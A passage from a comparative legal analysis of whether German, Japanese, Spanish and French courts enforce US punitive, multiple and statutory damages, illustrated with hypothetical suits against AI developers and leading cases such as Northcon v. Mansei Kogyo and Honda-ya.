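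The judges gave two further reasons, both about the consequences for Germany. They thought that punitive damages, which American courts set at their discretion, had pushed the economic burden of damages in the United States to the limit of "a calculable and insurable risk", in the translation published by EAPIL (2024). They also thought it unfair that a foreign claimant could collect far more from assets in Germany than a German claimant who had suffered a greater loss.

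The court's conclusion covers only "lump-sum punitive damages of a not inconsiderable amount", as quoted by Mohr Siebeck, the publisher of a new translation. According to the official summary, such awards are not enforceable "as a rule" (*regelmäßig*). A German court might therefore treat a small award, or one that the American court tied to a particular loss, differently.

### What a creditor can still collect

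The court itself stated one exception, under which a German court can enforce punitive damages to the extent that they compensate for a real loss that the rest of the judgment does not cover, such as pain and suffering, legal costs, or losses caused by the defendant's failure to pay.

John Doe could not use the exception because the Californian court had already awarded him $200,000 for his suffering. On Ungerer's account, his legal costs were covered too, because the court had ordered that his lawyer receive 40 per cent of whatever he collected. That reasoning is questionable, because the fee came out of the award. The lawyer's share of the $350,260 that the German court enforced was about $140,000, which left John Doe about $210,000 for losses that the court had accepted at $350,260. The problem is common, because American plaintiffs usually have to pay their own lawyers even when they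 win.

The exception would most help a plaintiff suing an AI developer in a state where punitive damages serve to compensate. Connecticut's common law, for example, limits them to the plaintiff's litigation costs, and a German court could probably enforce such an award. The exception would help less in California, where the statute describes punitive damages as a way to punish the defendant and make an example of it. There, the plaintiff would need something in the record showing that part of the sum covered a specific loss.

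The court also allowed partial enforcement where the compensatory and punitive amounts can be separated. In John Doe's case, the judges were willing to take the figures from the transcript. An American jury in an AI case normally states the two amounts separately, as the Los Angeles jury did with $3 million for each, so a German judge should be able to separate them easily. Ungerer thinks proportionality requires partial enforcement, because a court that can protect public policy by refusing part of a judgment has no reason to refuse all of it.

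Creditors have adapted to the ruling. A woman who had won compensation and $1 million in punitive damages in Wisconsin asked the German courts to enforce only the compensation, so the Federal Court of Justice did not have to consider the punitive damages when it decided her case in 1999.

German courts do not readily infer that a large award is punitive. The Federal Court of Justice warned against this in 2000 in a case about Panamanian law, and the lower court that reheard the case found no punitive damages. Another court reached the same result about a Dutch award in 2011. According to Okur (2024), in *Who's Afraid of Punitive Damages?*, Cedric Vanleenhove pointed out at a 2024 conference in Augsburg that the ban on reviewing the merits may lead a court to accept the label "compensatory" even on an excessive sum. An American lawyer who expects to collect in Germany therefore has a reason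 to ask the jury for more money for distress and less for punishment.

### Multiple and statutory damages

Brockmeier's *Punitive damages, multiple damages und deutscher ordre public* (1999) covers punitive and multiple damages, with particular attention to triple damages under RICO. No German court appears to have published a decision on whether to enforce multiple damages, so the 1992 reasoning is the best guide.

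The objection to unlimited discretion does not apply to tripling, because a company can work out in advance what a fixed multiplier will cost it. But tripled damages still exceed the loss, and they are partly meant to reward private claimants for enforcing the law, a purpose the court rejected. Ungerer adds that proposals to introduce triple damages into German law have failed. The shopkeeper's best chance of keeping the $4,000 that tripling added is for a German court to consider the sum too small to matter.

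Statutory damages have a better chance, because German courts already apply fixed sums. Under EU law, airlines owe passengers €250, €400 or €600 for denied boarding, and a business that pays a commercial bill late may owe €40 for the cost of collection. Ungerer classifies both as compensation for a typical loss. The shopkeeper could argue that her $500 for each unlawful marketing message is also compensation of this kind.

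The argument gets harder to make when the award rises with the defendant's guilt. US copyright law, which matters to AI developers because of the material they train on, allows up to $30,000 per work for ordinary infringement and up to $150,000 for wilful infringement. A German judge could compare the award with the licence fee the owner might have charged, which is one of the ways German courts calculate copyright damages. The part of the award that reflects only wilfulness would look like punishment.

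### Serving a punitive claim on a German company

German authorities will deliver an American complaint to a German company even if it demands punitive damages that no German court would enforce. The Hague Service Convention of 1965 governs delivery, and it lets a state refuse a request only if complying would infringe its sovereignty or security, which is a narrower ground than public policy.

The Federal Constitutional Court upheld this practice in 1994. According to Quimbee's *Proceedings Concerning the Constitutional Complaint of L . . . GmbH*, an American firm called Traditional Medicinals sued a Berlin company and its American subsidiary in a dispute over the distribution of pharmaceuticals and demanded punitive damages. It served the subsidiary in the United States but needed German help to serve the parent, which objected that delivery would violate its constitutional rights.

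The judges disagreed for two reasons. First, punitive damages may partly cover suffering and legal costs, and a German court could enforce that part, so the claim was not wholly objectionable. Second, delivery only exposed the company to a risk, since it could still object on public policy grounds if the winner tried to collect in Germany. The lower courts had added that any award might be enforced only against the company's American assets, which German courts could not protect anyway.

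Another panel of the same court was less sure, and between 2003 and 2005 it issued temporary orders stopping delivery in one case. It gave up that position in January 2013, when it refused to hear a complaint from a German company that had asked for an injunction to block delivery, as described in *German Federal Constitutional Court* (Bert, 2013). According to an order reprinted in IPRspr, a collection of German rulings on cross-border cases, the Constitutional Court has still not decided whether delivery must stop if the aim of a suit obviously violates indispensable principles of a free state under the rule of law.

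In another decision reported in IPRspr, involving a class action on behalf of more than 30,000 people, a German court held that neither a claim for punitive damages nor the prospect of pre-trial discovery makes a suit an obvious abuse.

A Munich AI developer that receives an American complaint therefore has to decide whether to defend itself. If it does not appear in court because German courts reject punitive damages, the American court can still enter a default judgment for whatever compensation the plaintiff proves. The developer has had proper notice, and the German judge may not reconsider the amount. The abuser in the 1992 case did not attend his trial and was left liable for $350,260.

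### German damages that resemble punishment

No creditor has brought a punitive award before the Federal Court of Justice since 1992, so the court has not revisited its position. Lutzi suspects that the uncompromising wording of the 1992 decision has deterred creditors, and finds that German scholars still firmly support the decision. Even if the United States ratified the Hague Judgments Convention, probably nothing would change, because Article 10 also allows courts to refuse to enforce punitive damages.

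Critics dispute the premise that German courts award damages only as compensation. Vanleenhove and De Bruyne argue that EU states have punitive elements in their own private law and so can object only to excessive awards. *The Conflict Between American Punitive Damages and German Public Policy* (2020), an essay in a Virginia law journal, proposes that German judges decide case by case, considering legal certainty and, as Italian and French courts already do, proportionality.

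The critics have good support in German case law. According to a translation by the University of Texas School of Law, the Federal Court of Justice decided in 1955 that judges setting damages for pain and suffering may consider how blameworthy the defendant was and how rich both parties are. These damages were meant to give the victim "satisfaction" as well as compensation. For violations of privacy and reputation, the court later treated satisfaction as more important than compensation.

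Princess Caroline of Monaco sued tabloid publishers that had printed untrue stories and unauthorised photographs of her. In 1994 the Federal Court of Justice held that the award should counteract the publisher's intention to profit from the violation, and in 1996 a Hamburg court awarded her DM180,000, about €150,000 in today's money. Princess Madeleine of Sweden won €400,000 in 2009 over faked photographs. In 2016 the television weather presenter Jörg Kachelmann won €395,000 over photographs that newspapers had published while he faced a rape charge, of which he was acquitted. These last two awards are close to the $400,000 in John Doe. A publisher had raised the comparison with John Doe in 2004, in a case about pictures of Caroline's baby daughter, and the Federal Court of Justice replied only that the facts were completely different.

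Ungerer and Lukas Rademacher, a law professor in Kiel, defend the distinction. Rademacher argues that satisfaction restores the balance between wrongdoer and victim, whereas punitive damages are a sanction detached from compensation. Ungerer points out that a German court awards a single sum, limited by the victim's suffering and the publisher's profit, with nothing added. He concedes that the 1992 court drew the distinction badly, because it stressed that German awards are proportionate to the harm, and punishment should be proportionate too.

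The reply works best for profits, because handing over its gains only returns a publisher to its original position, whereas punitive damages leave it worse off than if it had never published. The reply works less well for the size of awards. Ungerer justifies the refusal partly on the ground that American awards greatly exceed compensation, but John Doe's punitive damages were only about 1.14 times his compensation.

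The rule that damages only compensate applies to an AI developer as it did to the abuser, because it does not depend on who the defendant is. Its weak points would matter more in some AI cases than in others. If a developer knowingly cloned an actress's voice to sell subscriptions, a German court would itself want to remove the incentive, so an American award with the same aim would look less foreign. An award over a hiring tool that rejects applicants because of their ethnicity would also look less foreign, because EU law requires compensation for discrimination at work to act as a deterrent, and Rademacher considers these damages the one arguable exception to the compensatory principle. A wrongful-death award against a chatbot maker has no such close German counterpart.

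### Punishment without a criminal trial

The objection to punishment in a civil court fit the facts of the 1992 case. Punitive damages let private claimants seek punishment, but a public prosecutor had already done so, and a criminal court had sentenced the defendant for abusing minors. Punitive damages would have added a second penalty for similar conduct.

German criminal law applies only to human beings, and a company that breaks the law faces administrative fines instead. A German criminal court could not convict a Munich AI company, so an American jury that punishes the company is not taking over a criminal court's work. The company could still argue that regulators can fine it, and that a fine on top of punitive damages would punish it twice.

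Rademacher also defends the refusal by pointing to the protections that criminal defendants have. According to Lutzi, he stresses differences in how courts establish facts and in the standard of proof. California narrows the gap in the standard of proof by requiring clear and convincing evidence of malice. But the documents that prove an AI developer's state of mind usually come from the developer itself, whereas a person accused of a crime can refuse to help the prosecution. Rademacher's objection therefore has some force here, at least for managers whose own words become evidence.

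Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, told the Augsburg conference that American courts now award punitive damages far more often against businesses that neglected safety than against malicious individuals. Retribution makes little sense against a corporation, and she sees deterrence as the main purpose. Her account fits most AI suits better than the 1992 court's references to revenge, but it does not fully answer the court, which also excluded deterrence as a purpose of civil damages. That exclusion has become harder to defend. Lutzi (2026) uses the court's statement that civil law provides only for compensation as the starting point for *Schadensrecht im Wandel*, a volume on how German damages law has changed.

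Sharkey also described state laws that give 50 to 75 per cent of a punitive award in product cases to the state or a public fund. Such a law weakens the objection that punitive damages enrich the victim, since at least half of the money goes to the public, as a fine would. But it could create a new obstacle in Germany, because a court might see the state's share as a penalty owed to a foreign government.

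### Predictability and insurance

The 1992 judges wrote before the US Supreme Court limited punitive damages. Critics said even then that the judges had exaggerated how free American juries were, because statutes and case law already restricted awards and trial judges often reduced them. *U.S. Punitive Damages Before German Courts* (Tolani 2011) gives the example of a Ford Pinto whose petrol tank exploded in a collision. Ford had known of the defect before it sold the car. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, and the trial judge cut them to $3.5 million.

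The later limits make awards more predictable, and a German court that took predictability seriously would have to look at the law again. But they would not have changed the result for John Doe's award, which the German court refused to enforce even though its ratio of 1.14 to 1 was well within the single-digit ratio that the Supreme Court later adopted in 2003. Ungerer argues more broadly that American courts still have considerable leeway and that any award above the actual loss serves to punish.

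Jan Lüttringhaus, a law professor in Hanover, rejects the claim that punitive damages are uninsurable. To set a premium, an insurer needs to know how often a loss occurs and how large it tends to be. Okur reports that Lüttringhaus considers American data on punitive awards good enough for this. The law might still have reason to forbid such insurance, since a company whose insurer pays the award may not feel punished. Lüttringhaus answers that the company would still pay higher premiums and might struggle to find a new insurer, and that insurance makes it more likely that the victim gets paid.

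The insurance argument did not suit the 1992 case, because insurers do not normally cover a man's sexual abuse of a child. It suits companies, which do buy liability insurance. Lüttringhaus's reply to it is convincing for cars, medicines and other products with a long record in court, but it is weaker today for chatbots. There have apparently been no punitive verdicts against chatbot makers so far, so insurers cannot calculate an average. Losses may also arrive together, because a fault in one model can harm thousands of users, while insurers rely on most of their customers not having large losses in the same year. An AI developer could therefore make the 1992 argument on stronger facts than the court had, at least until enough verdicts accumulate.

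### Other claims on the same assets

The last reason for the refusal was fairness to claimants in Germany. Okur reports Ungerer's version of this argument, that a large punitive award can drain a company's assets or make it insolvent, so its other creditors lose out.

Suppose a Munich AI developer has €10 million in assets. American users hold a judgment against it for €4 million in compensation and €8 million in punitive damages, and injured German users have claims for €6 million. If a German court enforced the whole American judgment, the claims would total €18 million, and in an insolvency each creditor would receive about 56 per cent of its claim. The German users would get €3.3 million, and the Americans €6.7 million, which is more than they lost. If the court refused to enforce the punitive part, the claims would total €10 million and everybody would receive full compensation.

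This reason is stronger against an AI developer than it was against the abuser, because one product can injure many people in several countries, who must all be paid from the same assets. It does not apply if the developer can pay everyone, as the largest companies probably could. It also does not explain why the court treated punitive damages differently, since a very large American award for pain and suffering reduces the same assets, and in 1992 the court enforced one that was about forty times the usual German amount.

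## Enforcing a US punitive award in Japan

Japanese courts refuse to enforce the punitive part of a US judgment, as German courts do, but they readily enforce the rest. *Foreign Judgments Recognition and Enforcement in Civil and Commercial Matters in Japan* (Elbalti, 2019) concludes that a foreign judgment is very likely to be recognized and enforced unless there is a good reason against it. Takasugi (2019), a law professor at Doshisha University, considers it conceivable for a company to ignore a foreign lawsuit if it expects no further dealings with that country, because the winner would find nothing there to seize. But the winner can bring the judgment to Japan, so ignoring a lawsuit in California is risky for a company with all its property in Japan.

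### The action for an enforcement judgment

Under article 24 of the Civil Execution Act, the creditor sues the debtor in a district court for an enforcement judgment, which declares that the foreign judgment may be executed in Japan. The creditor must sue where the debtor has its seat or, if it has none in Japan, where it has seizable property. A creditor of an Osaka AI developer would sue in the Osaka District Court. A creditor of a Californian developer could sue in Tokyo if the developer had a bank account there. Like section 723 in Germany, article 24 forbids the court to retry the case.

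As in Germany, the decision must be final. Default judgments, summary judgments and orders for legal costs qualify, and an order to stop doing something can too. According to Elbalti, a settlement does not qualify, even if it has the force of a final judgment in the country where the parties made it. A family that settles with a chatbot maker may therefore be worse off in Japan than in Germany, even if an American judge has approved the settlement.

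Article 118 of the Code of Civil Procedure sets four tests:

- The foreign court had jurisdiction.
- The defendant received the summons properly, or appeared in court anyway.
- Neither the content of the judgment nor the procedure offends Japanese public policy.
- Courts in the foreign jurisdiction would treat a Japanese judgment in a similar way (reciprocity).

### Jurisdiction, service and reciprocity

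The leading ruling on jurisdiction concerned a secret technique for treating eyebrows. A Californian company licensed the technique to a Japanese company in 2003 and taught it to two of that company's employees in California in 2004. In 2006 the two set up a rival business in Japan, with salons and a school, and three former colleagues joined them. The Californian company sued all five in a federal court in California. In 2008 it won damages, including punitive damages, and an order forbidding them to use the technique in the United States or Japan. It then asked the Japanese courts to enforce the judgment, except for the punitive damages.

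The Tokyo High Court refused to enforce any part of the judgment, because the former employees had acted in Japan and the company had not proved that it suffered damage in the United States. The Supreme Court of Japan (2014) sent the case back, holding that Japanese judges should basically apply Japan's own rules on international jurisdiction to the foreign court, and then ask whether recognising the judgment is appropriate in the circumstances. Westlaw Japan (2014) describes this as the Supreme Court's first statement of the test since Japan enacted those rules in 2011.

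Under the Japanese rules, a victim can sue where the wrong took place, including where the harm occurred, unless harm there was ordinarily unforeseeable. The creditor must prove as an objective fact that the defendant's act caused damage in the country of the judgment. For an injunction, it is enough to show that harm is likely there, and jurisdiction may then extend to a connected claim for damages. The eyebrow company therefore got a second chance to show that its former licensee's employees might use the technique in the United States.

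An Osaka developer that sold the bookkeeping assistant to the shopkeeper in Ohio would probably lose on this point, since her loss in Ohio was foreseeable. A developer that only published a model on a Japanese website and had no customers in the United States could argue that it had no reason to expect an injury there. The court has not decided such a case. Because the Japanese judge examines the facts on jurisdiction independently, a creditor who won by default should keep evidence of where the harm happened.

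If the losing side appeared in the foreign court, its appearance can cure invalid service when the winner seeks enforcement in Japan. In a case about a Hong Kong judgment, the winners had a Japanese lawyer hand the court papers to a man living in Kobe and to a Japanese company. The Supreme Court of Japan (1998) held that this service was invalid because the Hague Service Convention did not allow private delivery of this kind. But the losers had sent a lawyer to the Hong Kong hearing, and this cured the defect even though the lawyer contested the Hong Kong court's jurisdiction.

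Elbalti reports that Japanese courts have refused judgments because the plaintiff sent the complaint to Japan by post, and have rejected service without a Japanese translation regardless of how well the defendant understood the original language. The Tokyo High Court was more lenient in 2015, but in that case the plaintiff had served the papers in the United States on a defendant who understood English. An American suing a Japanese AI developer should therefore serve the complaint through official channels and attach a translation, even if the developer's staff work in English.

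Reciprocity is rarely an obstacle to enforcement. Elbalti lists eleven American states and the District of Columbia for which Japanese courts have accepted it, including California, New York and Texas. Florida, where the jury in the Tesla case sat, is not on the list. But between 1983 and 2019, Japanese courts rejected reciprocity only for Chinese judgments, so it is unlikely to block a Florida judgment.

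### Notice of the judgment

Public policy protects the losing party's chance to appeal as well as to defend. The case that settled this also led to the later ruling on part-payments, so its facts are relevant to both points.

Honda-ya Inc. runs Japanese restaurants in California. In March 2013 the company and its two founders sued an Osaka property company in Orange County, alleging that the defendant had taken their business model and trade secrets. The defendant's lawyer answered the complaint but later withdrew with the court's permission. The defendant then missed a court date, and in March 2015 the court entered a default judgment for about $275,500.

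In California, the winner normally sends the loser notice of the judgment, but the restaurant's lawyer mailed it to the wrong address. According to the Japanese law firm Oh-Ebashi (2019), the defendant's lawyer had given the court an outdated address when withdrawing, and the restaurant's lawyer used a similar but not identical one. The defendant did not appeal within the 180 days allowed, and the judgment became final.

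The Osaka High Court refused to enforce any of the US judgment because Japanese public policy, in its view, requires that a judgment be served on the losing party. The Supreme Court of Japan (2019) disagreed, because countries differ in how they notify parties of a judgment and article 118 requires service only of the summons. But it held that a foreign procedure violates public policy if the losing party could have been notified of the judgment but neither learned its content nor had a real opportunity to learn it, and so lost the chance to appeal.

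The High Court then re-examined the evidence and found, according to Takasugi's (2022) commentary on the case, that the property company had learned of the judgment through an email sent in the Californian proceedings about four months before the appeal deadline. The judgment therefore passed the test.

A Japanese AI developer that does not appear at a US trial could invoke the 2019 rule against the whole judgment, including compensatory damages, but only if it did not know about the judgment. The winner can easily reduce this risk by emailing the developer a copy and keeping proof of receipt.

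### *Northcon v. Mansei Kogyo*

Japan's position on punitive damages goes back to a dispute over a lease. In 1979 Mansei Kogyo, a Japanese company, agreed with a developer in Oregon on a project there involving Mansei's Californian subsidiary. According to Kono's *Zur Anerkennung eines amerikanischen Urteils über punitive damages in Japan*, the subsidiary signed the lease in January 1980, cancelled it a month later on the ground that the other side had deceived it, and sued in California. Northcon I, a partnership set up to take over some of the developer's tasks, countersued, accusing Mansei and its president of fraud.

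In May 1982 the Californian court ordered Mansei and its president to pay $425,251 in compensatory damages and $40,104.71 in costs. It ordered Mansei alone to pay another $1,125,000 in punitive damages, about 2.6 times the compensation. An appeal court upheld the judgment in 1987, and Northcon sought to enforce it in Tokyo.

Three Japanese courts enforced the compensation and costs and refused the punitive damages, but each gave a different reason for the refusal:

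| Court | Why it refused the $1,125,000 |
|---|---|
| Tokyo District Court, February 1991 | Japan can accept punitive damages in principle, but the Californian court had not adequately justified such a large sum |
| Tokyo High Court, June 1993 | Punitive damages resemble a fine, so this part was not a civil judgment at all |
| Supreme Court, July 1997 | Punitive damages conflict with the basic principles of Japanese tort law |

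Northcon could thus enforce $465,355.71 of the $1,590,355.71 it had won, or about 29 per cent, plus interest.

The District Court's approach would have been the best for later creditors, since a better-reasoned award might have been enforced. Its critics objected that a Japanese judge who asks whether the Californian evidence justified the award is retrying the case. The High Court's approach would have excluded punitive damages before public policy was considered. The Supreme Court took neither approach. It decided the matter under public policy and so, as Elbalti notes, indirectly accepted that punitive damages are civil.

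### Punishment as a task for the state

The Supreme Court of Japan (1997) accepted that a mere difference from Japanese law does not offend public policy. To decide whether punitive damages conflict with the basic principles of Japanese law, it compared the purposes of the two systems. Californian punitive damages aim to punish and deter, which makes them similar to criminal fines in Japan. Japanese tort law, like German law, aims only to return victims to the position they were in before the wrong.

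The court acknowledged that compensation can also punish and deter a wrongdoer, but called this a secondary effect, not its aim. Japan punishes and deters through criminal and administrative sanctions. An award that lets the victim collect money for punishment and deterrence therefore conflicts with the basic principles of Japanese tort law.

The court did not ask whether $1,125,000 was excessive, so its reasoning applies equally to small punitive awards. Nor did it ask how closely the dispute was connected with Japan, although Japanese doctrine generally requires a close connection before a court may use public policy, and some authors have criticised the omission. The land was in Oregon and the tenant was Californian, and the connection to Japan was the parent company and its president.

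The division of labour that the court described works well inside Japan, where a prosecutor or regulator can punish what a civil court cannot, but less well across borders. If an Osaka developer's chatbot injures a user in Ohio, Japanese authorities may have no power to punish the developer, or little interest in doing so. American prosecutors and attorneys general could still act, but a Japanese court would be unlikely to enforce their fines. The developer could then escape punishment by keeping its money in Japan. This is a reason to doubt the rule, though the court would probably answer that legislatures and treaties should fill gaps in public punishment.

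### Money already collected in California

After 1997, creditors usually asked Japanese courts only for the compensatory part, as the eyebrow company did. Honda-ya tried something more ambitious. The Californian default judgment consisted of these sums:

- $184,990 in compensatory damages
- $519.50 in costs
- $90,000 in punitive damages

The total was $275,509.50, with interest at 10 per cent a year. In May 2015 the Californian court transferred to the creditors some claims that the property company held against an affiliate, and in December they received $134,873.96. They then asked the Osaka courts to enforce the remaining $140,635.54. They argued that this would not involve enforcing punitive damages, because the remainder was less than the $185,509.50 they had won in compensation and costs.

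The dispute was about which debt the money collected in the United States had paid off. The Osaka District Court applied all of it to compensation and costs, leaving $50,635.54 unpaid. The court reasoned that applying any of it to the punitive damages would leave more compensation to collect in Japan, with much the same effect as enforcing the punitive damages.

The Osaka High Court, rehearing the case in 2019, accepted the creditors' argument. It held that Japanese public policy prevents punitive damages from having effect in Japan, but that the debt still exists in California. It reasoned that because the money came from a Californian enforcement procedure, it reduced the Californian judgment as a whole. The court allowed the full $140,635.54.

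The Supreme Court of Japan (2021) unanimously restored the District Court's figure. Because the punitive part of the award has no effect in Japan, a Japanese court cannot treat it as an existing debt when deciding which debts a payment reduced. The payment therefore counts only toward the rest of the award, even though a foreign court collected the money.

Stated generally, the crediting rule is that every payment under the American judgment counts first against the part that Japan recognises. Leaving interest aside:

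**Amount enforceable in Japan = C − R, or zero if R is greater than C**

C is the compensatory damages plus costs, and R is the money the creditor has already received under the judgment. The punitive damages, P, do not appear in the formula. For the High Court, the enforceable amount was the unpaid balance of the whole judgment, C + P − R, up to a maximum of C. In Honda-ya's case, the two formulas give results exactly $90,000 apart:

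| How the American payment counts | Enforceable in Japan | Total from both countries |
|---|---|---|
| Against compensation and costs only (District Court and Supreme Court) | $185,509.50 − $134,873.96 = $50,635.54 | $185,509.50 |
| Against the judgment as a whole (High Court) | $275,509.50 − $134,873.96 = $140,635.54 | $275,509.50 |

On the High Court's approach, the creditors would have collected their entire award, including every dollar of punishment.

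The creditors had already collected it. The High Court had allowed provisional enforcement, and in October 2019 the property company paid ¥22,424,347. The Supreme Court calculated that the company had owed only $50,635.54 plus $23,361.71 in interest, or ¥8,073,840 at that day's exchange rate. It ordered the creditors to return the difference of ¥14,350,507, with interest at 5 per cent a year. A creditor who provisionally enforces a contested judgment in Japan may therefore have to repay the money with interest.

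### Collecting in Japan first

The formula depends on what the creditor has received by the time the Japanese court decides. A creditor who has collected nothing abroad can ask for all of C. Midorikawa, a Japanese disputes lawyer, notes in *Japanese Law Update #4* that Honda-ya could apparently have enforced its compensation in Japan first and then pursued the punitive damages in the United States, where a court would let it collect the full award.

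In this case, the order of collection made a difference of $90,000, because the claims against the affiliate yielded nearly $135,000, more than enough to pay the punitive damages. But the District Court ruled in November 2016 and the case ended in May 2021, and in that time a debtor could move its American assets or go bankrupt. A creditor who finds money in California will therefore often prefer to collect it at once.

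It is uncertain whether a Japanese court would enforce the compensatory part of a judgment if the creditor announced a plan to collect the punitive part elsewhere later. Elbalti (2021), in *The Supreme Court of Japan on Punitive Damages…*, asks whether such an intention would matter. The Supreme Court's 2021 reasoning gives no clear ground to refuse. The judge has to decide what part of the judgment is valid in Japan and how much of that part remains unpaid, and a plan to seize a Californian bank account changes neither answer.

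The reverse problem arises when the debtor has already paid punitive damages abroad and wants them back. Takasugi supposes that the Californian procedure had brought in $250,000, which is $64,490.50 more than compensation and costs. Since Japanese law does not recognise the punitive debt, a Japanese court might regard the excess as unjust enrichment, a gain that the recipient has no legal basis for keeping.

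The debtor's claim is difficult because the court may have to apply Californian law. Japan's choice-of-law statute generally applies the law of the place where the enrichment occurred, and under Californian law the creditor was entitled to the money. The court could apply a different law if the claim had a closer connection elsewhere, or reject the Californian result as contrary to Japanese public policy. No ruling appears to settle the point. Even if the debtor won, it would probably need to find the creditor's property in Japan to collect, because an American court is unlikely to help undo a payment made under an American judgment.

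### Critics and defenders of the Japanese rule

Elbalti thinks the crediting rule follows logically from the absolute rejection of punitive damages, and criticizes that rejection instead. In Elbalti's view, the court missed a chance in 2021 to let judges enforce some punitive awards, such as those not manifestly disproportionate to the loss. The punitive award against the property company was about half the compensation, so it would have been a good candidate for enforcement.

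Kono had argued since the 1990s that, instead of rejecting punitive damages wholesale, a Japanese court should make the creditor prove that enforcing the amount above what Japanese courts usually award would not offend public policy. Kono worried that victims would otherwise lose compensation for pain and suffering that had been included in the punitive sum instead of the compensatory one. In such cases, the proposal is fairer than a blanket refusal. It is less clear what a creditor could prove when the punitive sum compensates for nothing, because the court objects to punishment itself. The proposal could also draw judges into the facts of the American case, as happened in the District Court in 1991.

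Honma (2024), in a case note for Kanazawa University's law journal, suggests a way round that problem. Without reopening the evidence, the judge would read the state's law to see what kind of loss punitive damages cover there. If the state limits them to roughly the amount of the victim's lawyers' fees, Japan would have no reason to refuse them. But this approach would not have helped Northcon or Honda-ya, because the Californian statute has a punitive purpose.

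Honma nevertheless defends the crediting rule. If a payment abroad could reduce the punitive debt, creditors would collect abroad first and come to Japan for the shortfall, and the refusal to recognise punitive damages would become pointless. This is a good argument against the High Court's approach, but creditors can also act strategically under the Supreme Court's rule, since one with enough time can start in Japan and still collect everything.

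Other scholars object to the court's statement that nobody can regard the punitive debt as existing. They say it ignores other legal systems, since the debt plainly exists in California. Honma reads the statement more narrowly, as a description of how Japanese courts must assess the debt, and thinks the court should have worded it better. Satoshi Watanabe proposes dividing foreign payments between the punitive part of the judgment and the rest, in proportion to their size. He treats the punitive part as a natural obligation, a debt that can be validly paid although no court will enforce it. On the figures in Honda-ya, about $90,800 of the money collected in the US would have gone to compensation and costs, and about $94,700 would have remained enforceable in Japan. This approach respects Californian law more than the Supreme Court's did, but Japanese enforcement would still help the creditor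 collect part of the punitive damages.

According to Elbalti, the better view is that Japanese courts apply public policy as it stands when the creditor seeks recognition, not as it stood when the American court decided. On that view, creditors who already hold judgments could benefit if the Supreme Court softened its position.

### Punitive elements that cover a real loss

In the Hong Kong costs case, the losers had acted in bad faith, so the Hong Kong court ordered them to pay most of the winners' legal costs, over HK$1.2 million. Japan's Supreme Court acknowledged that this unusually high rate contained a punitive element, but it enforced the order because the sum did not exceed what the winners had actually spent. The ban therefore allows a foreign court to have a punitive motive for making the wrongdoer pay a real cost, as long as the court does not add money on top.

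The Japanese and German approaches differ more in method than in result. In 1997 the Japanese Supreme Court found that California's punitive damages were meant to punish and deter, and it refused to enforce any of the punitive award. The German court also rejected those aims in 1992, but it left open enforcement of any part of a punitive award that compensates a loss not covered elsewhere. The Japanese Supreme Court has never stated such an exception for punitive damages. Elbalti infers one from the Hong Kong ruling, and if that is correct, a Connecticut punitive award limited to litigation costs could be enforceable in both countries.

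The same ruling is the best guide to multiple and statutory damages, which the Supreme Court did not address in any of these cases. A Japanese court would probably enforce only the $2,000 subscription fee out of the shopkeeper's $6,000 in tripled damages. The fact that the legislature fixed the multiplier in advance would not help her, because the Supreme Court objected to the payment in 1997 because of its purpose, not because it was unpredictable.

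Her $5,000 in statutory damages is more likely to be enforced, as in Germany, because Japanese courts do not require a foreign award to match local amounts if its purpose is acceptable. Elbalti reports that they have enforced a Korean judgment with agreed interest of 48 per cent a year, although Japanese law allowed at most 20 per cent, and a Californian order for lawyers' fees about 1.7 times what a Japanese court would have awarded. Japanese courts would probably be as likely as German courts to refuse the increase for wilful copyright infringement.

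## Enforcing in countries that accept some punitive awards

A German or Japanese court's refusal to enforce a US punitive award does not bind courts in other countries, so the creditor can try again wherever else the developer has assets. The highest courts of Spain, France, Italy and South Korea accept that foreign punitive awards can be enforceable, but under different conditions.

Suppose the developer of the shopkeeper's bookkeeping assistant has its seat in Osaka and bank accounts in seven other countries. The shopkeeper's Ohio judgment is final and includes $50,000 in compensation, $100,000 in punitive damages and $6,000 for the tripled subscription fee. The accounts must belong to the developer itself, because a foreign subsidiary is a separate company that the Ohio court did not order to pay anything.

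### Counterfeit labels in Spain

Spain's Supreme Court was the first in Europe to enforce punitive damages, in November 2001. The American company Miller Import and an Italian company had accused the Spanish firm Alabastres Alfredo of counterfeiting their trademark labels, and a federal court in Houston had tripled their damages. The Spanish ruling does not include the amount.

According to Vanleenhove, the Spanish judges agreed that compensation is a principle of public policy, but they found penalties in several parts of Spanish law, including contract law, and saw nothing wrong with them. Under Spanish doctrine, the legislature should try milder measures, such as civil penalties, before criminal punishment. On this view, a punitive payment in a civil case helps limit the use of criminal law, whereas the German court had seen it as an intrusion on the public prosecutor's work.

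The judges then asked whether the amount was proportionate. It helped that a statute prescribed the tripling, so the defendant could foresee it, and that the award protected intellectual property, an interest that market economies share. The court enforced the award even though the case was closely connected with Spain, where the defendant had made the labels.

It is unclear how far the ruling reaches. Marta Requejo Isidro, a Spanish specialist in cross-border law, notes that under the Spanish Civil Code only repeated Supreme Court rulings create settled case law, and this is only one ruling. As Lutzi reports, she also finds that the court did not explain what to measure the punishment against, or whether a creditor can collect the acceptable part of an excessive award. The only later decision, from Barcelona in 2019, gives little guidance. The ruling would best fit increased copyright damages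 won by an artist or publisher whose protected works an AI developer wilfully copied, since these also rest on a statute and protect intellectual property.

### The catamaran in France

Peter Schlenzka and Julie Langhorne, a Californian couple, paid $826,009 for a catamaran from the French builder Fountaine Pajot. A storm in the port of La Rochelle had badly damaged the boat before delivery, and the seller had made superficial repairs and told the buyers nothing. In 2003 a Californian court awarded them:

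- $1,391,650.12 in compensatory damages
- $1,460,000 in punitive damages
- $402,084.33 in lawyers' fees

France's Supreme Court, the Cour de cassation, ruled in December 2010 that punitive damages do not in themselves violate public policy, but do when the amount is disproportionate to the loss and to the debtor's breach of contract. The court upheld the refusal to enforce this award because the punitive damages greatly exceeded the price of the boat and the cost of repairing it.

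The couple collected nothing in France, not even their compensation, because they had not asked the French courts to enforce the compensation alone if they refused to enforce the punitive part. A French judge cannot grant what nobody has requested. A creditor can avoid this outcome by including this alternative request in her application.

Some commentators infer that punitive damages in France cannot exceed compensation. That limit would be strict, since the couple's punitive damages were only about 5 per cent higher than their compensation. The result also depends on what counts as loss. If the court had added the lawyers' fees to the compensation, the ratio of punitive damages to compensation would have fallen to about 0.8 to 1. Vanleenhove suggests instead that a judge could allow more when the defendant behaved worse. That would make sense for a developer that lied deliberately, but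 the French judge would have to assess the defendant's conduct, which is close to a retrial.

### Two helmets in Italy

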